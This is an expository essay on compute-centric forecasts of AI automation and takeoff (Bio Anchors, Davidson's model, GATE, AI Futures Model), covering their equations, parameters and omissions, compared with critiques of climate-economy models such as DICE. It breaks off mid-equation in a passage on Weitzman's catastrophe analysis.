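# What compute-centric models of AI progress leave out, and why it matters

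## What compute-centric models are and what they are used for

Compute-centric models forecast when artificial intelligence will be able to do most of the cognitive work people now do, and how long it will take to get from automating part of that work to automating all of it. In these models, AI capability depends mainly on the computing power developers use, the efficiency of their algorithms and the money they spend on both. The best-known examples come from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the research institute Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The models can account for anything else that could change the date, such as an electricity shortage or a government order to stop, only through its effect on one of those inputs. Much of the dispute over the models concerns what they leave out, and whether the omissions make the forecasts too early, too late or too certain.

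### The basic quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.5, for example, is one FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) uses Nvidia's H100 as its reference chip, which cost about $30,000 and performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, or 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At the speed above, a single H100 would have needed about 16,000 years to train it.

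With numbers this large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. A one-kilometre walk and a 10,000-kilometre flight differ by four orders of magnitude. Fivefold annual growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, because 10<sup>0.7</sup> is about 5.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability an algorithm gets from a given amount of compute, relative to a base year. It works like a car's fuel economy, where a better engine takes the car further on the same tank. Effective compute multiplies the two:

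effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a car's fuel economy doubles, it can go as far on 40 litres as it previously could on 80. Similarly, a developer who uses five times as much compute, with algorithms three times as efficient, has fifteen times the effective compute, a gain of about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Outsiders know much less about efficiency than about compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves around threefold a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models after adjusting for the fall in hardware prices. For training, the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Over three years, that range compounds to a gain of between 8 and 125,000 times. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation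 in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists two key uncertainties behind its forecast date: the measurement of algorithmic progress, and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate.

### Why forecasters chose compute

Insight has no standard unit of measurement, but outsiders can often estimate training compute from two numbers: the model's parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and the tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. The usual estimate is six times the product of the two, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's public database of more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950 gives forecasters a long series to work with.

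The series has also been fairly smooth, which makes extrapolation tempting. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, roughly 10,000-fold in all. The supply of AI chips has grown less regularly. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

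Scaling laws link compute to capability. They are simple formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it is trained on. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested the link on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, on training compute, release period and developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute used to train the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while efficiency gains shared across the industry were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

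That is good support for using compute to forecast the frontier, with some limits. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation, and two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turned compute into a score. The data also stop early in the era of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose by 6 points a year for models without this ability, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI also reports that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. Compute is still the best single predictor available, but a forecaster who tracked only compute would have missed that acceleration.

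In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of the day. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would close that gap by about 2016, a prediction Erdil and colleagues consider remarkably accurate. Moravec's date for human-level AI was less stable, moving from 2010 when he wrote in 1988 to 2040 when he wrote in 1999. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model (2025)*, the AI Futures Project nonetheless judges that forecasting AI progress from computing power has a surprisingly good record, partly because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing around 2000, both pointed to the late 2020s. A handful of forecasts picked out in hindsight is weak evidence, but the alternatives are weak too. A 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median date of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the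 milestone.

### A capability, a takeoff and an economic effect

The models yield several kinds of output, and people often mistake one for another.

A capability date is when AI becomes able to do something, whether or not anyone has put it to work. Tom Davidson, who built an influential model for Open Philanthropy, makes this distinction in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), where the target is AI that could "readily" perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The blog Astral Codex Ten, explaining the model to lay readers, gives the example that even a very smart AI cannot fix a pipe until someone connects it to a robot body.

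Davidson measures takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate 100%. Assuming that the endpoint arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than three months, a 50% chance that it lasts less than three years, and an 80% chance that it lasts less than ten. If takeoff instead runs from the automation of 20% of AI research to the automation of all of it, his chance of a takeoff under three years drops to about 30%, because he expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy.

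Two forecasters may both expect full automation in 2035, but if one expects 20% automation in 2034 and the other in 2027, they would advise a government very differently. In a compute-centric model, however, the same assumption often affects both the date of full automation and the speed of the transition. Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed for full automation was 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Lowering it to about 10<sup>31</sup> brings the date closer and raises his probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year from 25% to 40%.

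The economic effect comes when firms and governments use the capability, which can be well after AI acquires it. Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. He guessed that going from use in 20% of tasks to use in more than 95% would take about ten years, provided the AI does what its developers intend. So a model could correctly predict full capability in 2030 even if output figures for 2031 showed little change. Those figures wouldn't refute the prediction, because it was about capability, not output.

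Even forecasts of AI capabilities need to be distinguished by which capability they date. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli's objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) weakens the second forecast but not the first. Tadepalli argues that their main new evidence bears only on the automation of AI research. The next step, to AI that outperforms experts at virtually all tasks, may have to wait for data from fields outside AI, and the evidence doesn't address that possibility.

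### Joining AI to the economy

An integrated assessment model joins a technical or physical system to the economy in one set of equations, so that each can affect the other. Economists first used such models widely for climate policy. In those models, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces production. Epoch AI also calls GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model it released in March 2025, an integrated assessment model. In GATE, investment buys compute, compute lets AI automate tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, described it as an integrated assessment framework. The long debate over how far to trust climate-economy models therefore applies almost unchanged to the AI models.

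Golub's case for building such a model was only that written-down equations provide "a starting point to argue about". Arguing well about a model requires knowing which quantities its equations determine. A variable is exogenous if the modeller sets it from outside, and endogenous if the equations determine it. In a household budget, the salary is usually exogenous and the amount left over for savings is endogenous. In Bio Anchors, Open Philanthropy's earlier model, algorithmic progress was exogenous because algorithms improved at a steady rate whatever else happened. Davidson made it endogenous by having it respond to research spending and to the work of AI itself, which brought the forecast dates forward.

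Events inside a model cannot change an exogenous variable. If the modeller fixes the growth of investment in advance, it stays the same whether AI products succeed or fail. Models also omit some factors entirely. In GATE, population growth is exogenous (0.25% a year by default), investment is endogenous, and the supply of training data is omitted.

For this reason the outputs are conditional forecasts, which hold only if a stated condition is met. Epoch AI uses that term for GATE's results and does not offer them as its own predictions. The results assume, among other things, that AI improves solely through more computation and better algorithms. Some of the results are plainly unrealistic. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's launch post, points out that with default settings the model immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Epoch AI recommends reading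 the results as a qualitative description of how AI and the economy might interact.

Forecasts are often repeated without their conditions. The 2027 date from Lifland and colleagues is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some year if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Anyone who gives 60% as the headline figure is assuming, without saying so, that politics will not produce a slowdown.

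Some forecasters adjust a model's results by hand to account for what it omits, and these adjustments can make the forecast slower or faster. When the AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median date for the full automation of coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and data shortages. But he expected the takeoff after that point to be faster than the model predicted, and raised the probability that it would take less than three years from 43% to 60%. One of his main reasons was that the model left out the automation of chip design and production.

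### Who relies on the forecasts, and what errors cost

AI companies use concepts from compute-centric models in their safety policies. Erdil and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to the capabilities of the company's models, as an example of a developer planning with effective compute. The policy uses the measure more than any forecast, but a company that sets checkpoints in effective compute needs some idea of how soon it will reach them. Epoch AI reports that the UK government cites its research. Epoch AI also projects how many models will exceed given levels of training compute up to 2030, which matters to regulators considering rules based on such thresholds. Funders have been involved from the start. Open Philanthropy produced Bio Anchors, and Davidson wrote his takeoff report as part of his work there.

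If the forecast date is too late, AI arrives before the safety tests, security and laws are ready. Based on their 2027 date, Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and call for pausing or substantially slowing frontier development. If their date is too early by a decade, a long pause could delay medicines and economic growth for little gain in safety, and people would take the next warning less seriously. Funders also rely on the date when choosing between projects that produce results within a year or two, which make more sense if AI arrives early, and training researchers and building institutions, which make more sense if it arrives late. Which mistake is worse depends largely on how much harm AI would do if it arrived before people were prepared, which most of the models leave out.

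False certainty is also harmful because it removes the reason to hedge. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported feeling somewhat more confident in their forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. By November, they interpreted METR's evidence from Anthropic as showing a speedup of that size. A government that had planned on this not happening would have had less than three months' notice. Tadepalli, who at first endorsed METR's findings, now thinks people are revising their dates too quickly. If he is right, a funder who assumed a 2027 date and spent everything would have no money left.

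## How the models turn spending into dates

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors (2020), Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023), Epoch AI's GATE (2025) and the AI Futures Model (December 2025, revised in 2026) share a basic calculation. Each estimates how much effective compute AI needs to do a given share of human work, then how quickly developers will reach that amount. The models differ mainly in how they derive that requirement and in how much AI helps to build its successors.

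### The calculation they share

Write C for training compute, A for algorithmic efficiency and E for effective compute:

E = C × A

C is the money a developer spends on a training run multiplied by the number of FLOP each dollar buys. So E can rise through more money, cheaper computation or better algorithms. Because these three factors multiply, their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude.

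The modeller then chooses a threshold, the effective compute at which AI could do all the tasks in question, and a lower point at which it could do some of them, such as 20%. The distance between the two points is the gap. Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude, compute grows fourfold a year (0.60 orders) and algorithms improve threefold a year (0.48 orders). Effective compute then grows by 1.08 orders a year, and the gap closes in

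4 ÷ 1.08 = 3.7 years

That is the length of the takeoff. The dates also depend on how far today's AI is from the start of the gap. If that distance is another two orders of magnitude, partial automation is 1.9 years away and full automation is 5.6 years away.

The growth rates in this example never change. Three of the four models instead make algorithmic efficiency depend on research, using a form of equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

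growth rate of A = θ × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−φ</sup>

R is research effort, which modellers measure in people or money, and θ is a constant they choose to match past progress. The exponent λ is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent φ is usually above zero because people find the easy improvements first. With λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32, doubling research effort speeds up progress by 32%, while each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by 20%.

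Steady progress therefore requires ever more research. If research effort grows at a constant rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/φ times as fast. This ratio, called the returns to research, is 1.25 with the values above.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's Bio Anchors model forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Its main input was a range of estimates of the compute needed to train such AI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra based these estimates on biological quantities, including the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years (about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) and the vastly larger amount that evolution needed to produce the brain. *GATE* takes 10<sup>36.5</sup> FLOP as Cotra's rough central estimate, with a range from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>.

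Part of that range comes from uncertainty about how long an AI must "think" for each piece of training data. If it needs a month rather than ten seconds, training takes about five orders of magnitude more compute.

The rest of the model consists of trends Cotra fixed in advance. FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run rises to about $200 billion, then grows by 3% a year. After that, effective compute grows by only about 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, less than a quarter of the rate in the base example.

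Comparing this growth with the range of requirements gives, for each year, a probability that somebody could train transformative AI. The median year was 2050. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* later kept the same structure but let users change the trends and estimated the requirement differently.

Because Cotra's trends are exogenous, progress in 2041 would be no faster even if AI were doing half of all research by 2040.

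### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses Cotra's estimates of the compute required but lets partly capable AI speed up research. In its best-guess scenario, AI trained with 10<sup>32</sup> effective FLOP can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and AI trained with 10,000 times as much, 10<sup>36</sup>, can perform all of them.

The evidence for the size of that gap is thin. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and other animals suggested about two. He considered anything from one to eight plausible.

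The longer *Takeoff speeds report* explains that, in this model, automating a task requires both an AI that can do it and enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace the people doing it. For example, an AI that can write emails hasn't automated email until there are enough copies to write everyone's.

Investment grows slowly until AI can automate about 6% of tasks, when its value becomes widely recognized. World spending on AI chips then doubles roughly every three years. The share of chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. The people and money going into hardware research grow by 17% a year, and those going into software research by 25%. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

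AI adds to this human effort. When AI takes over half the tasks in a research project, the people who used to do them can move to the other half, which at least doubles the project's output. The project may also use far more AI labour on the automated tasks than people supplied, but the remaining human tasks limit the gain. Under Davidson's assumptions, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)<sup>3</sup>. The multiplier is between two and eight when x is 50%, and between four and 64 when x is 75%.

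Davidson built the full model in stages, which shows how much each part matters. Simple arithmetic like the base example, with growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, gave a takeoff of eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment lengthened it to twelve, and adding AI's help cut it to five. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The median takeoff fell to three years, partly because the typical gap in those runs was narrower than four orders of magnitude.

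With the same range of training requirements, Davidson's median for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors. He attributed about six years of the difference in his best-guess scenario to AI speeding up research and economic growth before it could automate everything.

In the base example, widening the gap without moving the threshold makes takeoff start earlier but doesn't change when it ends. In Davidson's model, this feedback makes takeoff end earlier too, because AI starts helping with research sooner. If the gap is narrow, so that AI can do little until it can do almost everything, takeoff ends later but is more sudden.

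### When software progress alone can accelerate

Now suppose AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort R rises in proportion to efficiency A. The research equation becomes

growth rate of A = θ × A<sup>λ − φ</sup>

If λ/φ, the returns to research, is above one, software progress accelerates even without extra chips. If it equals one, the growth rate of efficiency stays constant, and if it is below one, the growth rate falls.

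With λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32, each doubling of efficiency takes about 5% less time than the one before. If the first took a month, the equation implies that infinitely many doublings would happen in about a year and a half. In reality, algorithms would reach some limit first.

Davidson's estimate for software was 1.25, just above one, though he called part of the data behind it shaky. He thought this kind of acceleration was more likely than not once AI could do all cognitive work, and he expected the first doubling after that point to take a month or less.

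The research organisation Forethought returned to the question in 2025. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that automated researchers would soon outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude, making progress much faster than it is now. It then uses an economic model of technological progress to assess whether the pace would keep rising. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that algorithms could improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching their limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

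The argument's weak point is its assumption that research effort keeps pace with the number of AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips to run experiments, and the number of chips is fixed. If α is the exponent on research labour alone, with compute held constant, then acceleration requires α, rather than λ, to exceed φ. In the simple model that METR published in February 2026, α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35, while φ, the exponent for rising difficulty, lies between 0.3 and 1. With nearly any combination of those values, software progress would slow down unless developers kept adding chips. Past returns of 1.25 don't show that progress would accelerate with a fixed number of chips, because experiment compute was also growing when researchers achieved them.

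A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated that research.

### GATE

GATE has three modules, which pass money, computing power and labour to one another in a loop.

The AI development module turns money into effective compute. Society can spend the money on chips, hardware research or software research. Hardware research improves only the chips bought afterwards, while a better algorithm improves every chip already in use. About 30% of chips wear out or become obsolete each year.

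Both kinds of research follow the equation above, but with R measured in dollars. Because useful research labour grows less than proportionally with spending, λ falls from 0.4 to 0.14. With φ at 0.32, the returns to software spending are only about 0.44. AI helps research only by making the economy richer, so GATE lacks the direct feedback that mattered so much in Davidson's model.

*GATE* also caps algorithmic efficiency, which grows more slowly as it nears the cap. The paper gives the default cap as 10,000 times the 2025 level in one place and 100,000 times in another. Those are 4 and 5 orders of magnitude, which leave much less room for improvement than Forethought's 6 to 16.

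Expanding the stock of chips quickly is expensive because factories and specialised equipment take years to build. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost. If g is the rate at which society adds chips, as a fraction of the existing stock per year, the cost per chip is multiplied by

((1 + ag)<sup>χ</sup> − 1) ÷ (χag)

By default, a is 2 years and χ is 4. With these values, adding chips at 10% of the stock a year costs about 1.3 times the normal price, rising to 10 times the normal price at 100% and 100 times at 300%. These rising costs slow the growth of compute far more than a fixed price would.

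The automation module uses effective training compute to calculate the share of tasks AI can do. The share starts at 10% and stays there until training compute reaches about 10<sup>30.5</sup> effective FLOP. It then rises by about 15 percentage points with each further order of magnitude, reaching 100% at 10<sup>36.5</sup>.

Letting an AI compute for longer on a task can partly make up for a smaller training run. By default, 100 times as much computation per task has the same effect as ten times as much training, and this trade-off can add at most 2.5 orders of magnitude.

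The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so full automation was nearly 11 orders of magnitude away. Better algorithms can supply only four or five of those. More money and better chips must supply at least three, even if longer computation helps as much as possible.

GATE's default threshold may also use the wrong base year. Cotra's estimates assume 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures efficiency relative to 2025, and the explanation of its default doesn't mention a conversion. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, converting the threshold would lower it by 2.4 orders of magnitude and bring GATE's dates forward.

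The macroeconomic module combines machines with human and AI labour to produce output. Tasks depend on one another, which limits how much abundant labour for some of them can raise total output. In one example from the paper, unlimited labour for a third of tasks raises it by a factor of only 2.25. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who maximises society's welfare, then divides output between consumption and investment, and the loop begins again.

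Two optional parts make the planner less well-informed. One accounts for research spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people other than those who paid for it. Real companies tend to underinvest in research because they don't capture these benefits, so the option makes research look less productive to the planner. By default, the planner sees research as if only an eighth of the money counted.

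The other option adds uncertainty about how much automation each amount of compute will bring, which the planner normally knows in advance. The planner instead considers several possible curves, which look the same at first but level off at different points, and rules each one out as AI passes the point where that curve levels off. Fear of a plateau can delay investment, but the true curve always reaches full automation, so the option can't represent a world in which AI permanently stalls short of it.

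The model projects investment, automation and economic output over time. With the median settings, AI that can do almost everything arrives in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. GATE's calculations can also produce numerical errors, so Epoch AI suggests that users who get a surprising result change a setting slightly and see whether the answer jumps.

### The AI Futures Model

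The AI Futures Project thinks recent measurements of AI performance are better evidence about the threshold than the human brain is. Its model also forecasts narrower milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, which a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, followed by AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

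The forecaster assumes how fast the leading developer's compute and human workforce will grow. The model divides the compute between training, experiments and running AI coders. Experiment compute and the human and AI coders together determine how many experiments the developer can run. The model multiplies that number by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, to get research effort. The research equation turns that effort into better algorithms, which raise effective compute and so improve the AI's coding and taste.

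Improvements in taste can accelerate progress without more chips or coders. This happens if each doubling of effective compute improves taste by more than it makes further progress harder. The condition is the same as before, except with better researchers instead of more researchers. It was met in 38% of simulations using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. In the median case, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. Takeoff can still be fast in such cases because computing power keeps growing.

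In December 2025, the model set the threshold using METR's measurements of task length. METR records how long people take to complete coding tasks, then finds the task length at which AI succeeds a given share of the time. The forecaster guesses what task length an Automated Coder must handle, then extrapolates the trend to find the effective compute needed to reach it.

Both the guess and the extrapolation are uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, wondered whether tasks lasting a month would be enough or whether the right figure was 100 years. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last. METR found that changing the parameter that controls this could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

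The August 2026 revision by Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the threshold. Their favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version of the method starts with Kokotajlo's estimate that uplift is currently 2 and would need to reach 20. In this method, the uplift minus one, which is the improvement over having no AI, grows exponentially. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is 21 months, or May 2028.

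The starting value is contested. A METR study found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Staff at Anthropic, who may overestimate the benefit, reported about 4. With the other numbers unchanged, starting at 1.2 gives 33 months and starting at 4 gives 13 months.

The third method extrapolates revenue. In a simple version from the December post, leading AI companies earn about $20 billion a year, and their revenue grows 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But nobody knows how much revenue corresponds to a given capability, and no industry has grown that fast for so long.

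Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that the three methods gave similar dates. But all three use the same model of research, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake in its equations. The August revision changed one part of those equations so that better algorithms take effect only after a developer has trained a new AI model with them, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

The forecasters combine the three methods using their own weights, then adjust the results by judgement. In August, their median dates for an Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, assuming developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

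### Which numbers matter most

Changing one number at a time in the base example gives a sense of scale:

| Change | Years to close the gap |
|---|---:|
| None | 3.7 |
| Gap of 2 orders of magnitude instead of 4 | 1.9 |
| Gap of 8 orders of magnitude | 7.4 |
| Compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold | 5.1 |
| Compute stops growing | 8.4 |
| Algorithms improve twofold a year instead of threefold | 4.4 |
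| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 2.5 |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, to ninefold a year | 2.6 |

Apart from a complete halt in compute growth, the size of the gap makes the biggest difference. Davidson tested the inputs to the full model in a similar way and found that the threshold mattered most for takeoff speed, followed by the gap, then the penalty for doing research in parallel and the returns to software research.

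An error in the threshold shifts the forecast date more when effective compute is growing slowly. The range from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP spans eight orders of magnitude, which takes 7.4 years to cover at the growth rate in the base example and more than 30 years at the slow rate Bio Anchors assumed for later decades.

METR's simple model is a check on the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. It doesn't use task length, and in it AI never quite automates all AI research. Its median date for 99% automation is still 2032. For that date to fall after 2036, research difficulty would have to rise fast and automation would have to increase slowly with effective compute. The division of credit between researchers and compute has little effect because both are growing quickly.

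The threshold and the gap describe AI that doesn't exist yet, so forecasters have the least evidence for several of the inputs that matter most, and adding equations to a model doesn't remove that uncertainty.

### What each model includes and leaves out

*GATE* gives an unusually full list of its own limitations, which could bias its forecasts in different directions. Leaving out training data could make its dates too early. The model also omits AI's contribution to research outside computing, such as medicine or materials science, which could make its economic forecasts too low. Treating all algorithmic progress as extra compute could cause errors in either direction, because an algorithm that reduces the compute needed for existing tasks may not make new ones possible.

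The model also simplifies work. Tasks differ only in how hard they are to automate, with no distinction between physical and mental work, and no new tasks appear. Workers who lose a task to AI either switch to another immediately or never work again. The model has no wages, prices or competing companies, and no laws that reserve certain jobs for people. It also doesn't represent electricity supply separately from the general cost of expanding compute.

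The table compares all four models, with "outside" standing for exogenous.

| Factor | Bio Anchors | Davidson's model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute needed | Outside, from biology | Outside, from Bio Anchors | Outside, from Bio Anchors | Outside, from task length, coding uplift or revenue |
| Spending on AI | Outside | Partly endogenous: assumed growth rates, plus the effect of higher output | Endogenous | Outside, through the compute forecast |
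| FLOP per dollar | Outside | Endogenous | Endogenous | Outside, through the compute forecast |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Outside | Endogenous | Endogenous | Endogenous |
| AI's work on AI research | Omitted | Endogenous | Omitted, except through higher output | Endogenous |
| Experiment compute | Omitted | Limits software research | Omitted | Limits software research |
| Effect of AI on world output | Omitted | Endogenous | Endogenous | Omitted |
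| Rising cost of fast chip expansion | Omitted | Omitted | Endogenous | Omitted |
| Limits on training data | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted; data keeps pace with algorithms |
| Delay between capability and use | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Competition between companies | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Regulation or deliberate slowdown | Omitted | Omitted | Outside, through optional caps and taxes | Assumed absent |
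| Catastrophic harm | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

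## What critics of climate-economy models found

Economists have argued for more than thirty years about omissions like those in the table above. Most of the argument has been about DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first built around 1990. DICE became the most widely used integrated assessment model of climate change. The US and other governments used it to estimate the cost of carbon emissions, and Nordhaus won a Nobel prize in 2018. The critics mostly accept that the model's results follow from its assumptions, but they dispute those assumptions and what Nordhaus left out.

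### From output to a carbon price

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version. It starts with economic output, which releases carbon dioxide (CO<sub>2</sub>):

industrial emissions = output × emissions per unit of output × (1 − share of emissions prevented)

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere and warms the planet. DICE assumes that doubling its concentration eventually causes 3 °C of warming. If current policies continue, warming reaches 3.6 °C in 2100.

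A damage function then turns warming into lost output. In DICE the loss grows with the square of the temperature rise T, in degrees Celsius:

share of output lost ≈ 0.34% × T<sup>2</sup>

In the model, 3 °C of warming reduces output by 3.1%, and 4.5 °C reduces it by 7.0%. The 3.1% consists of 1.6 percentage points from published studies, 1.0 from an estimate for climate tipping points, and 0.5 from the modellers' own allowance for whatever the studies missed.

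Climate-economy models use a discount rate to give future losses less weight than present ones. At a rate of 1% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $370 today, but at 5% it counts as less than $8. The social cost of carbon is the total discounted damage from one more tonne of CO<sub>2</sub>.

Finally, a social planner chooses how far to cut emissions, stopping when preventing another tonne would cost more than the damage it avoids. The carbon price that would produce those cuts rises to $115 a tonne by 2050. Emissions that year are 39% lower than they would be without controls, and by 2100 they are 84% lower. Warming in 2100 is 2.6 °C, and the gain over current policy is worth about $120 trillion today. Limiting warming to 2 °C would gain $107 trillion, close enough that a lower discount rate or a steeper damage function would justify the stricter target.

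### Functions chosen without data

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks models like this are close to useless for judging policy. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, begins with the discount rate, which economists often calculate as

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is how much less people's welfare counts merely because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics published in 2007, set δ at about zero and η at 1. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, Nordhaus's discount rate is 5.5% and Stern's is 2%. Damage of $1,000 a century from now is then worth about $5 today at Nordhaus's rate and about $138 at Stern's.

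Nordhaus's analysis implied a social cost of carbon of about $20 a tonne or less, and Stern's implied more than $200. Pindyck argues that each would have reached roughly the other's answer with the other's inputs. The 2023 version of DICE, Nordhaus's model, is just as sensitive to its inputs. Its estimate for 2020 is $32 a tonne at a discount rate of 5% and $485 at 1%.

Pindyck's second criticism is of the damage function, which he calls "completely made up". Modellers choose a curve that gives losses of a few percent for 2–4 °C of warming, in line with common opinion. Some cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, in support, but the panel took its numbers from a survey of these models. Nobody has observed what 5 °C of warming does to a modern economy. Barrage and Nordhaus accept part of this criticism and warn that their function isn't suitable above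 4 °C.

The form of the damage curve matters as well as its height. DICE subtracts damage from each year's output, but Pindyck cites evidence from 136 countries that higher temperatures reduce the rate of economic growth. Losses from slower growth compound, so an economy that grows by 1.9% a year instead of 2% is about 9% smaller after a century.

Modellers often respond to such doubts with Monte Carlo simulations. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) argues that the simulations add nothing if the modeller has also guessed the probabilities and the equation. In earlier work, he had taken three plausible distributions for future warming with the same average and variance, and they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming.

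More data can't settle the discount rate, because it is partly an ethical choice, but better studies could at least narrow the range of damage estimates at moderate temperatures. Pindyck's case is strongest for high temperatures, where there is no experience to study.

### Rare disasters

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought the high temperatures might matter more than everything else in the model. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts from the feedbacks that amplify warming. Without them, doubling CO<sub>2</sub> would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. With them, the figure is

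warming = 1.2 °C ÷ (1 − f)

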